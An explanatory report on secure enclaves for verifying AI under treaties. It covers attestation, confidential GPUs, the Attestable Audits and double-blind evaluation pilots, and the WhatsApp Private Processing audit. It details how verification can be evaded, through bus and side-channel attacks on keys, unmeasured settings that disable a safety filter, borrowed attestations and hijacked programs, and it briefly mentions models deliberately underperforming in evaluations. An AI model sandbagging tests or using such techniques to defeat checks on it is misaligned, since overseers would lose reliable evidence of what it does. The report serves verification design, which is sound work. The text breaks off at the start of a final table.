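# Secure enclaves for verifying AI code: what they can attest, and how side channels and physical attacks expose their keys and model weights

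## What an enclave has to prove when rival states check each other's AI

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a hardware-isolated area of a processor designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or changing the code and data inside. Companies use enclaves to run sensitive work on computers that belong to someone else, usually a cloud provider. The processor can also sign a statement of which code it has loaded into the enclave, and a remote party can check the signature. This interests people who work on international AI agreements because it seems to let them check what a computer runs without seeing its data.

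Suppose two rival states agree that certain data centres will run only one program, such as software that answers users' questions with an approved model and a fixed set of safety filters. State A, the verifier, wants proof that state B, the prover, is running only that program in its data centre. B will not let A read what its users type. It also will not hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, because anyone with a copy could run the model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) proposed enclaves for a similar problem, in which one state tests another's model. The enclaves would run only code that both sides had approved, and neither side would see the other's secrets.

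Cryptographic alternatives to enclaves need no special hardware, but they have drawbacks. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a given model produced a given output, but *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) puts the slowdown at several orders of magnitude. Homomorphic encryption allows computing on data that stays encrypted throughout, but by itself it does not show that the right operations took place. Enclaves are much faster. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports an overhead of under 7% for running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with an encrypted link between processor and accelerator. Enclaves are fast because they compute on decrypted data inside the chip, so their guarantees depend on the chip's security.

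### From isolated memory to a signed report

The first widely used enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single process. Newer designs, such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which is a software-defined computer with its own operating system. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine. A confidential GPU is an AI accelerator that extends the host processor's enclave to the accelerator's own memory and cores, and it has its own certificate chain. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the firm Confidential.ai, describes AMD's design in detail. Intel's design follows the same pattern under other names.

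Memory isolation comes first. On an ordinary server, a program called the hypervisor creates the virtual machines and assigns physical memory to each one, so it can read all of their memory. Under SEV-SNP the hypervisor still assigns memory, but the processor checks a table with an entry for every 4-kilobyte page. The entry records which virtual machine owns the page and the page's address within that machine. If the hypervisor swaps in another page, that page's entry lacks a mark that only the virtual machine can set, and the machine's next access fails. The virtual machine therefore reads back what it last wrote or gets an error.

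The memory chips, however, sit outside the processor, on modules that a technician can unplug. The processor therefore encrypts whatever it sends to them, using a separate key for each virtual machine, and the hypervisor never holds these keys. Inside the processor, the data is unencrypted. Even with memory encryption, an observer can still see which addresses the program touches. AMD's scheme is also deterministic, so writing the same value twice to the same address produces the same ciphertext. Current AMD parts can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from someone with a probe on the wires.

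The third step is the measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and settings loaded into the enclave. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the input changes. AMD's chip builds the measurement page by page as the virtual machine loads:

*d*ᵢ = SHA-384(*d*ᵢ₋₁, SHA-384(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ)

Here *d*ᵢ₋₁ is the value so far and SHA-384 is the hash function. Since each value feeds into the next, the same pages in a different order give a different result. In a typical launch, the measurement covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel with its initial files and settings, and the processor's starting state. It does not cover what the machine later loads from disk or over the network, normally including a large model's weights. The measured code must therefore check the weights itself, for instance against a hash written into it, and run only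 weights that pass.

In practice, this chain of checks often has gaps. ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, concluded in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that no cloud service for confidential virtual machines let customers audit the whole chain, though customers with their own bare-metal servers could close the gaps with expert work. Two states would also need to get identical bytes when they compile the agreed source code. A timestamp left in one file is enough to make the measurements differ.

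A hash alone proves nothing, because B could send the number that A expects. In remote attestation, the chip signs the measurement with a key it holds, so that a distant party can check what was loaded. The exchange roughly follows the description in the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). A picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the enclave over a secure channel. The enclave passes the nonce to the chip's security processor, which on AMD's chips is a small separate core with its own firmware. This core puts the nonce into a report of about a kilobyte, together with the measurement, the firmware versions, the chip's identity and settings such as whether debugging is off, and signs the report. A then checks the signature, looks for its nonce and compares the measurement with the one it expects. Without the nonce,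 B could record a good report and send it again later, when the machine was running something else. The enclave can also include a hash of its own encryption key in the report, so that A can check that the channel ends inside the enclave and not at some machine in between.

A still needs a reason to believe that the signing key belongs to a real chip. During manufacture, AMD fixes a root secret in each processor's fuses. The chip derives its attestation key, the private key that signs attestations, from this secret and the firmware version, so a firmware update produces a new key. AMD certifies the matching public key with a key for the product family, which AMD's root key has signed. A checks the signatures back to a copy of AMD's root certificate that it already holds, and checks AMD's list of revoked certificates. The trusted computing base of a security claim is everything that must work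 correctly for the claim to hold, including hardware, firmware and software. Here it includes the processor, AMD's protection of its own keys, the agreed program and the operating system underneath it.

Attestation can control the release of decryption keys. The enclave program's image is stored on disk unencrypted, so it can't safely contain secrets. Their owner encrypts them separately and keeps the key on a server elsewhere, which sends it only to an enclave whose attestation it has accepted. A company that rents machines can protect its weights from the cloud provider this way. Between states, it matters more whom the secrets are protected from. B does not need to hide its weights from its own staff, but it does want them decrypted only inside code that B has read, particularly if A wrote part of that code to test the model. Scher and Thiergart count the evaluator's test questions among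 A's secrets, and a state that saw the questions in advance could train its model to pass. A would release the key to its questions only to an attested enclave, which would run in B's building.

### Code loaded, secrets kept, nothing else running

Negotiators could easily treat an accepted report as proof of three different things: that the agreed code was loaded, that the secrets stayed secret, and that nothing else ran.

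Attestation directly addresses which code was loaded, but it has two limits. Asad and colleagues point out that a measurement identifies a program without showing that the program is correct, and that a report made at launch cannot show whether someone breaks into the running system later. The first limit matters less to two states that have both reviewed the source code than to a cloud customer. The second remains even if the verifier requests a new report with a fresh nonce, because that report carries the old launch measurement.

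An enclave only partly supports a claim of secrecy. Isolation and encryption keep the hypervisor out, but the program itself may send data out, through a bug or by design, and information may leak by physical routes that encryption does not cover. As Gloria Z observes, a user who cannot be sure which code is running cannot be sure of privacy either. The claim about the code also depends on secrecy, because the attestation key is a secret inside the chip. Anyone who copies it can sign a report for any measurement while running a different program. Even if a treaty did not require privacy, its parties would still have to worry about attacks that read secrets.

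An enclave cannot by itself prove completeness, meaning that no relevant computing took place outside what was attested or declared. An attestation report describes one virtual machine, and the hypervisor can start a second, isolated from the first, that runs another model. Even a small share of a data centre's chips matters. By Gloria Z's rough figures, 1% of a 10,000-GPU data centre would take about 100 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict training threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. Evidence that nothing else ran has to come from outside the enclave, through inspections or an accounting of all the chips.

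### Side channels, bus attacks and invasive attacks

A side channel is information that escapes through timing, memory-access patterns, power use or emissions, and not through the intended output. The Consortium's paper has a worked example from cryptography. To multiply a point on a curve by a secret number *n*, a program may go through the binary digits of *n*, doubling once for every 0 and doubling and then adding for every 1. If *n* is 13, or 1101 in binary, the steps run double, add, double, add, double, double, add. Someone who can tell the two operations apart by the power they draw reads off the digits, although every value in the calculation stays hidden. The remedy is to insert a dummy addition after each 0, so that all digits look alike, and the cost is wasted work. Language models leak in comparable ways. According to Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It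 Isn’t*, a blog post, an attack named TDXRay rebuilt users' prompts word for word from an encrypted Intel virtual machine, by watching which parts of the processor's cache the model's tokenizer touched. (The tokenizer cuts text into the units that a model processes.)

Bus attacks target the wires between the processor and its memory. The attacker places a device called an interposer between a memory module and its slot to observe or alter the traffic. The traffic is encrypted, but where the encryption is deterministic, repeated values produce repeated ciphertext, and an attacker who can guess some of the values can build a dictionary matching ciphertext to values. Intel says that WireTap, an attack on SGX by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, works this way. In another attack, Battering RAM, a team from KU Leuven and Birmingham used an interposer that actively interfered with the traffic,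 making protected memory appear at a second address where they could read and write it. Intel accepts that both methods can reach attestation keys. The equipment cost about $1,000 for WireTap and under $50 for Battering RAM, according to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. Both worked on an older type of memory, and a third attack, TEE.fail, has since extended WireTap's passive method to current servers.

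An invasive attack opens the chip package and uses laboratory instruments to read or alter the silicon, with the aim of extracting the root secret or a key derived from it. The Consortium mentions chip scraping and electron-microscope probes. Such work needs specialists and time with the hardware, and it may ruin the chip. But it can be done in any laboratory, and the stolen key can then be used on a different computer somewhere else. How much an attacker can do with one key depends on what records the verifier keeps. An AMD attestation key normally belongs to one identifiable processor, so a verifier with an inventory could notice if many machines' attestations were signed with the same processor's key. A verifier that checked only whether the signature was a genuine AMD one would miss this.

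### The host as customer's risk and as treaty suspect

A threat model states who might attack, by what means, and who is trusted. For commercial enclaves, MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from the American research organisation, lists a malicious insider at the cloud provider and a hostile customer on the same physical machine. Asad and colleagues point out that the company running the hypervisor usually owns the building too. SEV-SNP is designed to protect against that company as hypervisor operator, but relies on it as building owner not to attack the hardware physically. This suits the commercial market because a rogue administrator can attack through software from a desk, while someone who wants to fit a probe must first get past locks and cameras.

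Chip makers also exclude many physical attacks from what their enclaves protect against. Intel holds that its memory encryption does not cover interposer attacks, and its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) kept that position after the newest attack. SecurityWeek reports the same stance from AMD. Bertani et al., in *Confidential Computing*, compared four commercial designs and found that all of them treat architectural side channels as out of scope. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) reports that Intel and AMD also exclude microscope probing and fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs the chip to cause an exploitable error. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, is stricter about monitoring of the bus, which it counts among the basic physical attacks that enclaves should withstand. It excludes only long or intrusive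 work on the chip. It aims to make attacks uneconomic, but concedes that nation states may judge the economics differently.

Hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from the threat model for secure enclaves. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, rejects this exclusion, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Asad and colleagues take the bus attacks as confirmation that physical attacks belong outside the threat model. They are right about the specification, but Schneier has a point about what buyers expect. ANSSI notes that providers often present the technology as equal to a machine on one's own premises, which would include resistance to physical attack. The disagreement hardly matters for a treaty. If B reads a key off the memory bus, A cannot complain that the product failed, because the vendors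 never promised to prevent such attacks.

ANSSI sorts attackers into four types, and the difference between a cloud contract and a treaty shows in what becomes of each.

| Attacker | Commercial enclave | Treaty between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Another tenant on the same server | Defended against, side channels largely excepted | A minor figure, since B decides who uses the machine |
| Administrator of the host's software | The main adversary | B's staff, possibly under orders |
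| Someone with physical access to the server | Excluded by Intel and AMD | B itself, with a state's laboratories and time |
| The manufacturer, or someone able to coerce it | Trusted | A possible ally of either side |

Scher and Thiergart assume the adversary is a well-resourced state, and note that NVIDIA did not design its confidential computing to resist advanced physical threats. ANSSI advises anyone who fears a hostile provider to move to a trusted one, or to dedicated hardware in a controlled building. State A cannot follow this advice, because it needs to check state B's own machines. Rezabek and colleagues point out that an attestation report doesn't identify who operates the machine. It also doesn't show where the machine is, so a genuine chip in an unguarded room produces the same kind of report as one in a locked hall.

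The manufacturer is the harder case because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. If the United States were the prover, the verifier would be relying on companies that US courts and intelligence services could pressure. Gloria Z thinks depending only on vendors based in the same country is likely unacceptable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which is to revoke cryptographic keys so that a chosen verifier, rather than the vendor, has the authority to approve programs. This would not help if the manufacturer had kept copies of the secrets it put into the chips.

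*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that governance hardware should be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, meaning that it should make physical interference detectable even if it doesn't prevent it. Ansari models this standard on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It is easier to meet, because B would have to reach the chip without leaving a trace. However, the checks must begin before the servers arrive, since a seal fitted on arrival can't show whether B tampered with the processors in a laboratory the month before. Software can also read some side channels without breaking a seal.

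B, in turn, sees A as likely to steal its model weights, and any tool A brings could be a way to do it. The 2025 proposal on international agreements addresses one part of this problem by letting the approved program limit A's tests, so that A can run the model but not read individual weights at will. B would still have to confirm that the program has no hidden way to leak the weights and, if A or an ally of A designed the chips, that the chips have none either.

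## A safety test inside an enclave: the Attestable Audits prototype

A safety test puts the developer's secret weights and the auditor's secret questions into one machine. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a working prototype at the University of Cambridge for a developer and an auditor who distrust each other and use a cloud company's machine. The team had domestic regulation in mind, but the roles carry over to a treaty, with state B as the developer and state A as the auditor.

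### From two encrypted uploads to a published score

The auditor writes the audit code, chooses a dataset of test questions, and agrees on both with a regulator. The developer supplies the weights. The cloud company supplies an enclave, which starts from a public, open-source base image.

When it starts, the enclave generates a new key pair and publishes an attestation containing the image's measurement and the public key. The developer and the auditor each check the measurement and then upload their files, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them. The enclave runs the audit code on the model inside a sandbox, which stops a malicious upload from tampering with the enclave's own software. The audit code returns one overall result. The enclave then hashes the weights, hashes the audit code together with the questions, and obtains an attestation that includes these hashes. It publishes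 the attestation and the result in a transparency log, which anyone can consult later, and then shuts down.

In symbols, the log entry should contain

σ = Sign(*m*, H(*W*), H(*C*, *D*), *R*)

where *m* is the measurement of the base image, H is the hash function, *W* the weights, *C* the audit code, *D* the questions and *R* the result. Schnabl and colleagues describe the attestation as binding the result to the inputs. Their pseudocode, however, passes only the two hashes to the signing step and publishes *R* separately. In that version a dishonest host could put a different score next to a genuine signature. Adding *R* to the signed data would fix this.

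A user may later want to know whether the model answering a question is the one that passed the test. A new enclave downloads the log entry and includes it in its own attestation. The developer loads the model again, and the enclave stops unless the hash of the weights matches the entry. With each answer, the user gets a signed statement linking the weights' hash, the prompt, the answer and the score. The user can check all this without seeing the weights or the test questions. If the answer is harmful, the user can take the statement to the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

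The user can't check whether the test was any good. Some models can deliberately underperform in evaluations, and if a model hid a dangerous skill this way, the enclave would issue a valid attestation of a misleading score.

The prototype never shows the developer the audit code, and this would have to change for a treaty. B would be unlikely to let a program it has not read run on its weights, because the program could hide pieces of them in its output. Restricting the output to a score out of 500, which has only 501 possible values, would limit the leak to less than nine bits per run, provided that the base image enforces this format. It would be safer still for both states to read the audit code and keep only the questions secret.

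The prototype also relies on its host more than the description suggests, because it uses AWS Nitro Enclaves, and Amazon both makes the enclaves and runs the data centres. Schnabl and colleagues accept that everyone must trust the hardware vendor. They suggest repeating the audit on several vendors' enclaves, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. But each enclave would hold the weights and the questions, so breaking any one of them would expose both. Two states that trusted different manufacturers would therefore get a more believable score but put their secrets at greater risk.

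### What the prototype cost and how well it scored

The team tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Nitro Enclaves run on ordinary processors with limited memory, so the team compressed the weights to 4 bits each. It used 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test; XSum, a news summarization task; and ToxicChat, a collection of user messages that includes attempts to provoke toxic replies. For comparison, it ran the same compressed model on two machines without enclaves and a 16-bit version on a graphics processor (GPU).

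| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

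The enclave slowed the model by only about 10% but more than doubled the cost per token, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. Running without a GPU raised the cost far more. The paper's headline figure is 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference, but that matches the four-core run without an enclave. At the same prices, the enclave run cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference.

Copying the model into the enclave took up to two minutes. 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave, compared with eight minutes on the GPU. That is bearable for multiple-choice questions, but a test in which a model works through long tasks can use millions of tokens, and each million would take six days. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on confidential GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

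The team attributes the model's lower accuracy in the enclave than on the GPU to compressed weights and a shorter context (the amount of text the model can take in at once). Its protocol would let a developer audit the compressed model and then serve the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model was made from the full one. The attestation would be true, but the score would be for a different model from the one people were using. Two states would do better to test exactly what B deploys.

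A repeated test also might not give the same score. The three runs of the compressed model on ordinary processors differed by four percentage points on MMLU, which the team attributes to random sampling of the model's words. On toxicity, the enclave and GPU results amount to 12 and 13 bad replies out of 500, and that difference is too small to rank the two versions. A treaty that set a pass mark would need to specify how many runs count and how to treat a score just below the mark.

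### Twenty-eight minutes with Anthropic and the UK institute

The Cambridge team used a public model and public benchmarks, so there were no secrets to protect. A 2024 pilot involved two organisations that do have such secrets (the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute). The non-profit OpenMined supplied the software, PySyft. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes this pilot and focuses on how two organisations approve a joint computation.

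Each organisation put its private material on its own server, next to a fake version in the same format. A researcher could write the evaluation code using only the fake versions. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code and the rules for its use. The enclave was a confidential container on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 accelerator. It received the real material over an encrypted channel, ran the approved code, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

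The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with all the participants on a call. Moving the files, running the evaluation and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the remaining 27 minutes or so writing the computation together and agreeing to it.

A real test would probably take longer than those 27 minutes. The pilot's stand-ins for private material were GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. A short script for this is easy to read, but the software allowed the researcher to import outside packages, and reviewing those line by line could take months. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. The pilot didn't use a GPU cluster, and Trask and colleagues list leaks through the timing of traffic between GPUs as an open problem. Participants asked for a simpler display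 of the security checks, like the padlock in a web browser. That would suit companies that want to work quickly, but a state that relied on it would have to trust whoever wrote the display software.

OpenMined does not count the 2024 pilot as a full success. Its later post, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, says the pilot did not protect real confidential material on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and its partners have now done this. They tested a Gemini Flash-Lite model on unreleased prompts from the Singapore AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, a benchmarking group. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or, according to OpenMined, the responses.

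This comes closer to the treaty case because the enclaves ran in Google's cloud. The evaluators' secrets were stored on computers belonging to the company they were testing, just as A's questions would be stored in B's data centre. The evaluators still had to trust Google not to physically attack the hardware.

### Rebuilding the program from its source

In each of these systems, someone compares a measurement with an expected value. For two states, the expected value should come from source code that both have read. This requires a reproducible build, in which the same source and tools always produce the same bytes. A and B can then each compile the program on their own computers and compare hashes. They also need to agree on the tools, since a doctored compiler could add code that isn't in the source. Schnabl and colleagues published the base image, build scripts and hashes to let others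 repeat the build.

WhatsApp's Private Processing runs AI features, such as summaries of unread messages, inside AMD and NVIDIA enclaves to keep the messages hidden from Meta, which owns both WhatsApp and the machines. Before the launch, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that six consultants with access to the source code found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. They did not attempt physical attacks. They assumed the attacker was an insider at Meta with control of the host, which makes the audit unusually relevant to a treaty.

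At the time of the review, Meta's engineers compiled one piece of start-up firmware by hand and fetched it from internal storage. This firmware checks the hashes of the operating system's files before starting them. Hess and colleagues describe how an insider could swap in a version that compares only the first 4 bytes of each hash instead of all 32. Four bytes have only 2³² possible values, about 4.3 billion, so a computer can keep making small changes to a malicious file until the first 4 bytes of its hash match. The same search is infeasible when all 32 bytes are compared, because they have 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

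The altered firmware would have a new measurement, but if the insider hid the change in a legitimate update, Meta would approve and publish that measurement. Every later attestation would then match the published value. Ordinary tests wouldn't detect the change, because the firmware behaves normally until someone gives it the malicious file.

Meta now builds its software automatically and records which source each binary came from. Outsiders still can't rebuild everything, and Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) calls full reproducibility a continuing challenge. Meta publishes the binaries so that researchers can examine them. The audit judged this against a standard called "eventual transparency", under which malicious code may get into the system as long as someone is likely to find it eventually. The risk of discovery may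 well deter a company with a reputation to protect. It does little to protect B, because if A's code has already sent out the weights, finding the code a year later doesn't bring them back.

### How two behaviours can share one hash

Even a reproducible program can behave in ways that its measurement does not reveal. Suppose A and B agree on a program *P* that answers users' questions and passes every answer through a safety filter. When *P* starts, it reads a file on the host's disk that sets whether the filter is on, and the measurement does not include that file.

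| | What A expects | What B could run |
|---|---|---|
| Program | *P* | *P* |
| Settings file | filter = on | filter = off |
| Measurement | SHA-384(*P*) | SHA-384(*P*) |
| Behaviour | Blocks harmful answers | Gives harmful answers |

The two attestations match, and both are genuine. The remedy is the same as for the weights. The developers write the file's expected hash into *P*, and *P* stops if the file's actual hash is different. B could write a new hash into *P*, but that would change *P*'s measurement.

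Hess and colleagues found a more serious version of this in WhatsApp's system. The confidential virtual machine read some environment variables (named settings that programs look up when they start) from a disk image supplied by the host. One standard variable makes Linux load an extra library into a program before it runs. An insider could use it to run their own code with full privileges, and clients would still accept the attestation because the disk image was unmeasured. Meta fixed this by checking for dangerous variables and restricting the characters allowed in the variables.

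When a virtual machine starts, the hypervisor gives it tables describing its hardware, and these can include small programs that the operating system runs. The measurement did not cover these tables either. The auditors added one that described a fake device and confirmed that it could write to the virtual machine's memory. Someone reviewing only the AI software would have missed this gap. Meta's start-up firmware now checks the tables.

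Hashing a file is not always enough, either. Meta computed one digest for a whole folder of prompts or model weights by hashing the contents of each file and then hashing those hashes in alphabetical order of the filenames. The names themselves did not go into the calculation. The auditors' example has one file with instructions for summarising long conversations and another for short ones:

digest = SHA-256(SHA-256(long instructions), SHA-256(short instructions))

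An insider could rename the files without changing their order or the digest, so that the program reads the short instructions where it should read the long ones. Hess and colleagues suggest packing the folder into a single archive that keeps the filenames, and hashing that. Meta left the issue unresolved, replying that these folders can't contain code that runs unmeasured and that its internal reviews make the attack less feasible. Two states could not rely on one side's internal reviews to settle the matter.

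A file treated as data can also contain code. At the time of the audit, the system loaded model weights in Python's pickle format, which can carry program instructions along with the numbers, so a file listed as "weights" could have taken over the enclave. Meta fixed this. In a treaty, A may never see the weights, so the agreed program should accept only a format that holds nothing but numbers.

Language models have many settings that affect their behaviour. The Cambridge prototype fixed the context size, the maximum length of an answer, the random seed and two settings that control how freely the model picks its words. It also skipped any question too long for the context, so someone who could lower the context size without changing a hash could remove the longest questions from the test. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025) gives an idea of how many such items a service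 can have. It lists twelve categories of items that Meta logs, including the system prompts, the thresholds for integrity checks and a list of trending topics.

The software that checks attestations needs the same scrutiny. WhatsApp's app did not originally require a fresh nonce, so an attacker who broke into one enclave and stole its session keys could have reused its old attestation on a fake server indefinitely. The app also accepted the security patch level stated in the report without comparing it with AMD's certificate, and compromised firmware can report a false one. Meta fixed both flaws before launch. A would have to find such mistakes in its own checking software, and B would have no reason to point them out.

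### After launch

Most of what determines a running system's behaviour loads after the chip has taken its launch measurement, so Meta's design uses a chain of checks. A program in the measured initial file system contains the expected hash of the main file system and checks it before continuing. The main file system contains a package loader and a manifest, which lists the name, version and expected hash of each package that the machine may load. The loader compares every package with the manifest and with the package's entry in an outside log. The attestations that clients receive also include the packages' hashes.

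A and B could use the same method. They would agree on a small boot program and a manifest listing the model, the filters, the system prompt and the sampling settings. The boot program would be part of the launch measurement and contain the manifest's hash, so a change to any item would either stop the machine or alter the measurement. The boot program would also have to reject anything not in the manifest, or B could load something extra.

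This establishes what the machine loads but not what happens once the program is running, because later attestations repeat the launch measurement even if someone has broken in. B itself has a motive to break in. If the agreed program has a suitable bug, B can send its own enclave a specially written prompt, take over the program and use the accelerator for something else, while A keeps receiving valid attestations.

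Software can reduce this risk but not eliminate it. Meta runs its AI applications in containers separate from the base system, has removed unneeded services from the operating system and regularly restarts the machines. It also keeps a channel from the host open while each machine runs, for updates such as lists of revoked software. Each file sent through this channel is checked, but the checking code could also have bugs.

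An audit enclave is easier to defend than a chat service because it takes in the model and the test at the start, produces one result and shuts down. The data centres in the treaty example would answer prompts for months, and A could not tell whether a prompt came from an ordinary user or from one of B's engineers.

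## NVIDIA's confidential GPUs: what is attested, what is encrypted and what is not

The Cambridge audit prototype would need six days per million tokens, because its enclave runs on ordinary processor cores. To check large models at a useful speed, two states would need enclaves that include the GPU. NVIDIA's H100, from its Hopper generation, was the first commercial GPU to support this. NVIDIA has published overviews of the design but keeps most of the firmware and part of the software closed. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), from IBM Research and Ohio State University, worked out much of the undocumented design. They intercepted the exchanges between NVIDIA's software and an H100 and compared them with NVIDIA's patents, so parts of their account are inferred.

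NVIDIA's confidential GPUs require a host processor with Intel TDX or AMD SEV, according to the company's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). For AMD processors, the paper recommends SEV-SNP, a version of SEV that also protects against memory tampering. The confidential virtual machine on the host holds the program, configures the GPU and sends all the data the GPU receives.

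### From power-on to the first output

When B switches on an H100 server to run the agreed model, the GPU first checks its own firmware. A small processor on the chip runs start-up code that nobody can change after manufacture, and this code checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware that runs next. Some boards have a separate security chip that makes the same check. Later, the driver in the confidential virtual machine delivers the firmware for a second small processor, which manages the GPU. These files pass through unprotected memory, but the GPU runs them only if NVIDIA's signature is valid, so B can withhold the firmware but can't substitute its own.

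The GPU's identity comes from its fuses. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each chip, and only one security engine on the chip can read it. The GPU derives its attestation key by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware, so different firmware gives a different key, as on AMD's processors. Five certificates connect this key to NVIDIA:

NVIDIA's root → GPU model → provisioner → device identity key → attestation key

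Each one signs the next, and the attestation key signs the GPU's reports.

The driver and the GPU then agree on a shared master secret and derive 44 session keys from it. Eight copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU's memory, use 32 of these keys. Each engine has four, one for each direction at each of two software privilege levels. Most of the other 12 protect commands, fault reports and the erasing of memory. Every encryption uses a new counter value, so the GPU rejects replayed messages. The counter also makes the same data encrypt differently each time it crosses the link, which prevents an attacker from building a dictionary of repeated ciphertexts, as is possible with AMD's memory encryption.

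Confidential mode also turns on a firewall in the GPU that restricts what the host can read. Normally, the host's administrator can read the GPU's memory and control registers over PCIe, the link between the processor and its devices. To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues read the H100's 16 megabytes of register space from the host, four bytes at a time. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields returned nonzero values. NVIDIA has not documented what most registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exposed ones matter.

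Next, software in the confidential virtual machine requests the GPU's certificates and a signed report. It checks the signatures using its own copy of the root certificate in place of the one that came with the driver, and queries an NVIDIA online service to find out whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. The software compares these hashes with reference values that NVIDIA signs for each version of the driver and firmware. If they match, it sets a flag that marks the GPU as ready. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), the driver accepts no work in full confidential mode until this flag is set.

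Two states could rebuild the expected hashes for their own program from source code, but not the hashes for NVIDIA's firmware. Each could keep a copy of NVIDIA's reference values, so that nobody could change the list later without being noticed. They still could not read the firmware behind those hashes, so both would have to trust NVIDIA that the firmware does nothing beyond its stated function.

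Once the GPU is ready, the confidential virtual machine obtains the key to the model's weights through key release and uses it to decrypt the weights in the host's protected memory. It re-encrypts them with a session key and puts them in a bounce buffer, a stretch of ordinary host memory that both the GPU and the hypervisor can read. A copy engine fetches the encrypted weights, checks that nobody has altered them and decrypts them into a protected region of the GPU's memory. The user's prompt takes the same route. The GPU's cores then compute the first token, a copy engine encrypts it, and the virtual machine decrypts it and sends it to the user over a separate encrypted connection.

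Gu and colleagues had to infer this route for weights and prompts because the part of NVIDIA's software that handles them is closed-source. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) later provided direct evidence from the next generation of GPUs. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, the firm that published the AMD primer. While copying 8.25 gigabytes out of a B200 GPU, they counted 8.44 gigabytes passing through the host's decryption routine, as expected if the GPU encrypts all its bulk output.

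### Why the GPU's report depends on the host's

The GPU's report covers the chip, its firmware and its settings, but not the AI program, the weights or the safety filter. A genuine H100 with correct firmware can therefore produce a valid report even if it runs a forbidden model instead of the agreed one. The program, weights and filter are in the confidential virtual machine before they reach the GPU, so only the host's measurement, and the checks that the measured code makes, can show what they are.

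The ready flag does not change this. Software in the virtual machine sets the flag after a successful attestation, but NVIDIA's release notes say that a user can also set it by hand, so B could set it without checking anything if it controlled the virtual machine. In the GPU's developer mode, the flag is on from the start, even though attestation would fail. A can rely on the GPU check only if the host's measurement shows that the virtual machine contains code that runs the check and stops if the check fails.

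The virtual machine also holds the session keys and has full control over the GPU's configuration. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection. If B broke into the virtual machine, it could read A's test questions before they reached the GPU, or send the GPU different work. Encryption on the link would not prevent this, because B would control the virtual machine at one end of it.

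A genuine GPU report also doesn't prove that the GPU that produced it did the work. B could obtain the report from an H100 in one machine and run its real workload on an unprotected GPU in another. The TEE.fail attack uses borrowed GPU attestations this way.

To prevent this, A should first check the host's attestation and confirm that the measured program is the one it has reviewed. That program would then request a report from the GPU with a fresh nonce, check it, and send work only over the encrypted session it has tied to that GPU. A would then have good grounds to believe both reports, but its confidence in the GPU would depend on the host's attestation key. If B copied that key and forged the host's report, A could no longer rely on the GPU's report. The attacks on the host's memory bus therefore matter just as much to a treaty about GPUs.

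### Where the data is plain

Encryption protects data on most of the route between the chips, but not inside them. The table compares Hopper, Blackwell (the next generation) and Rubin (the newest).

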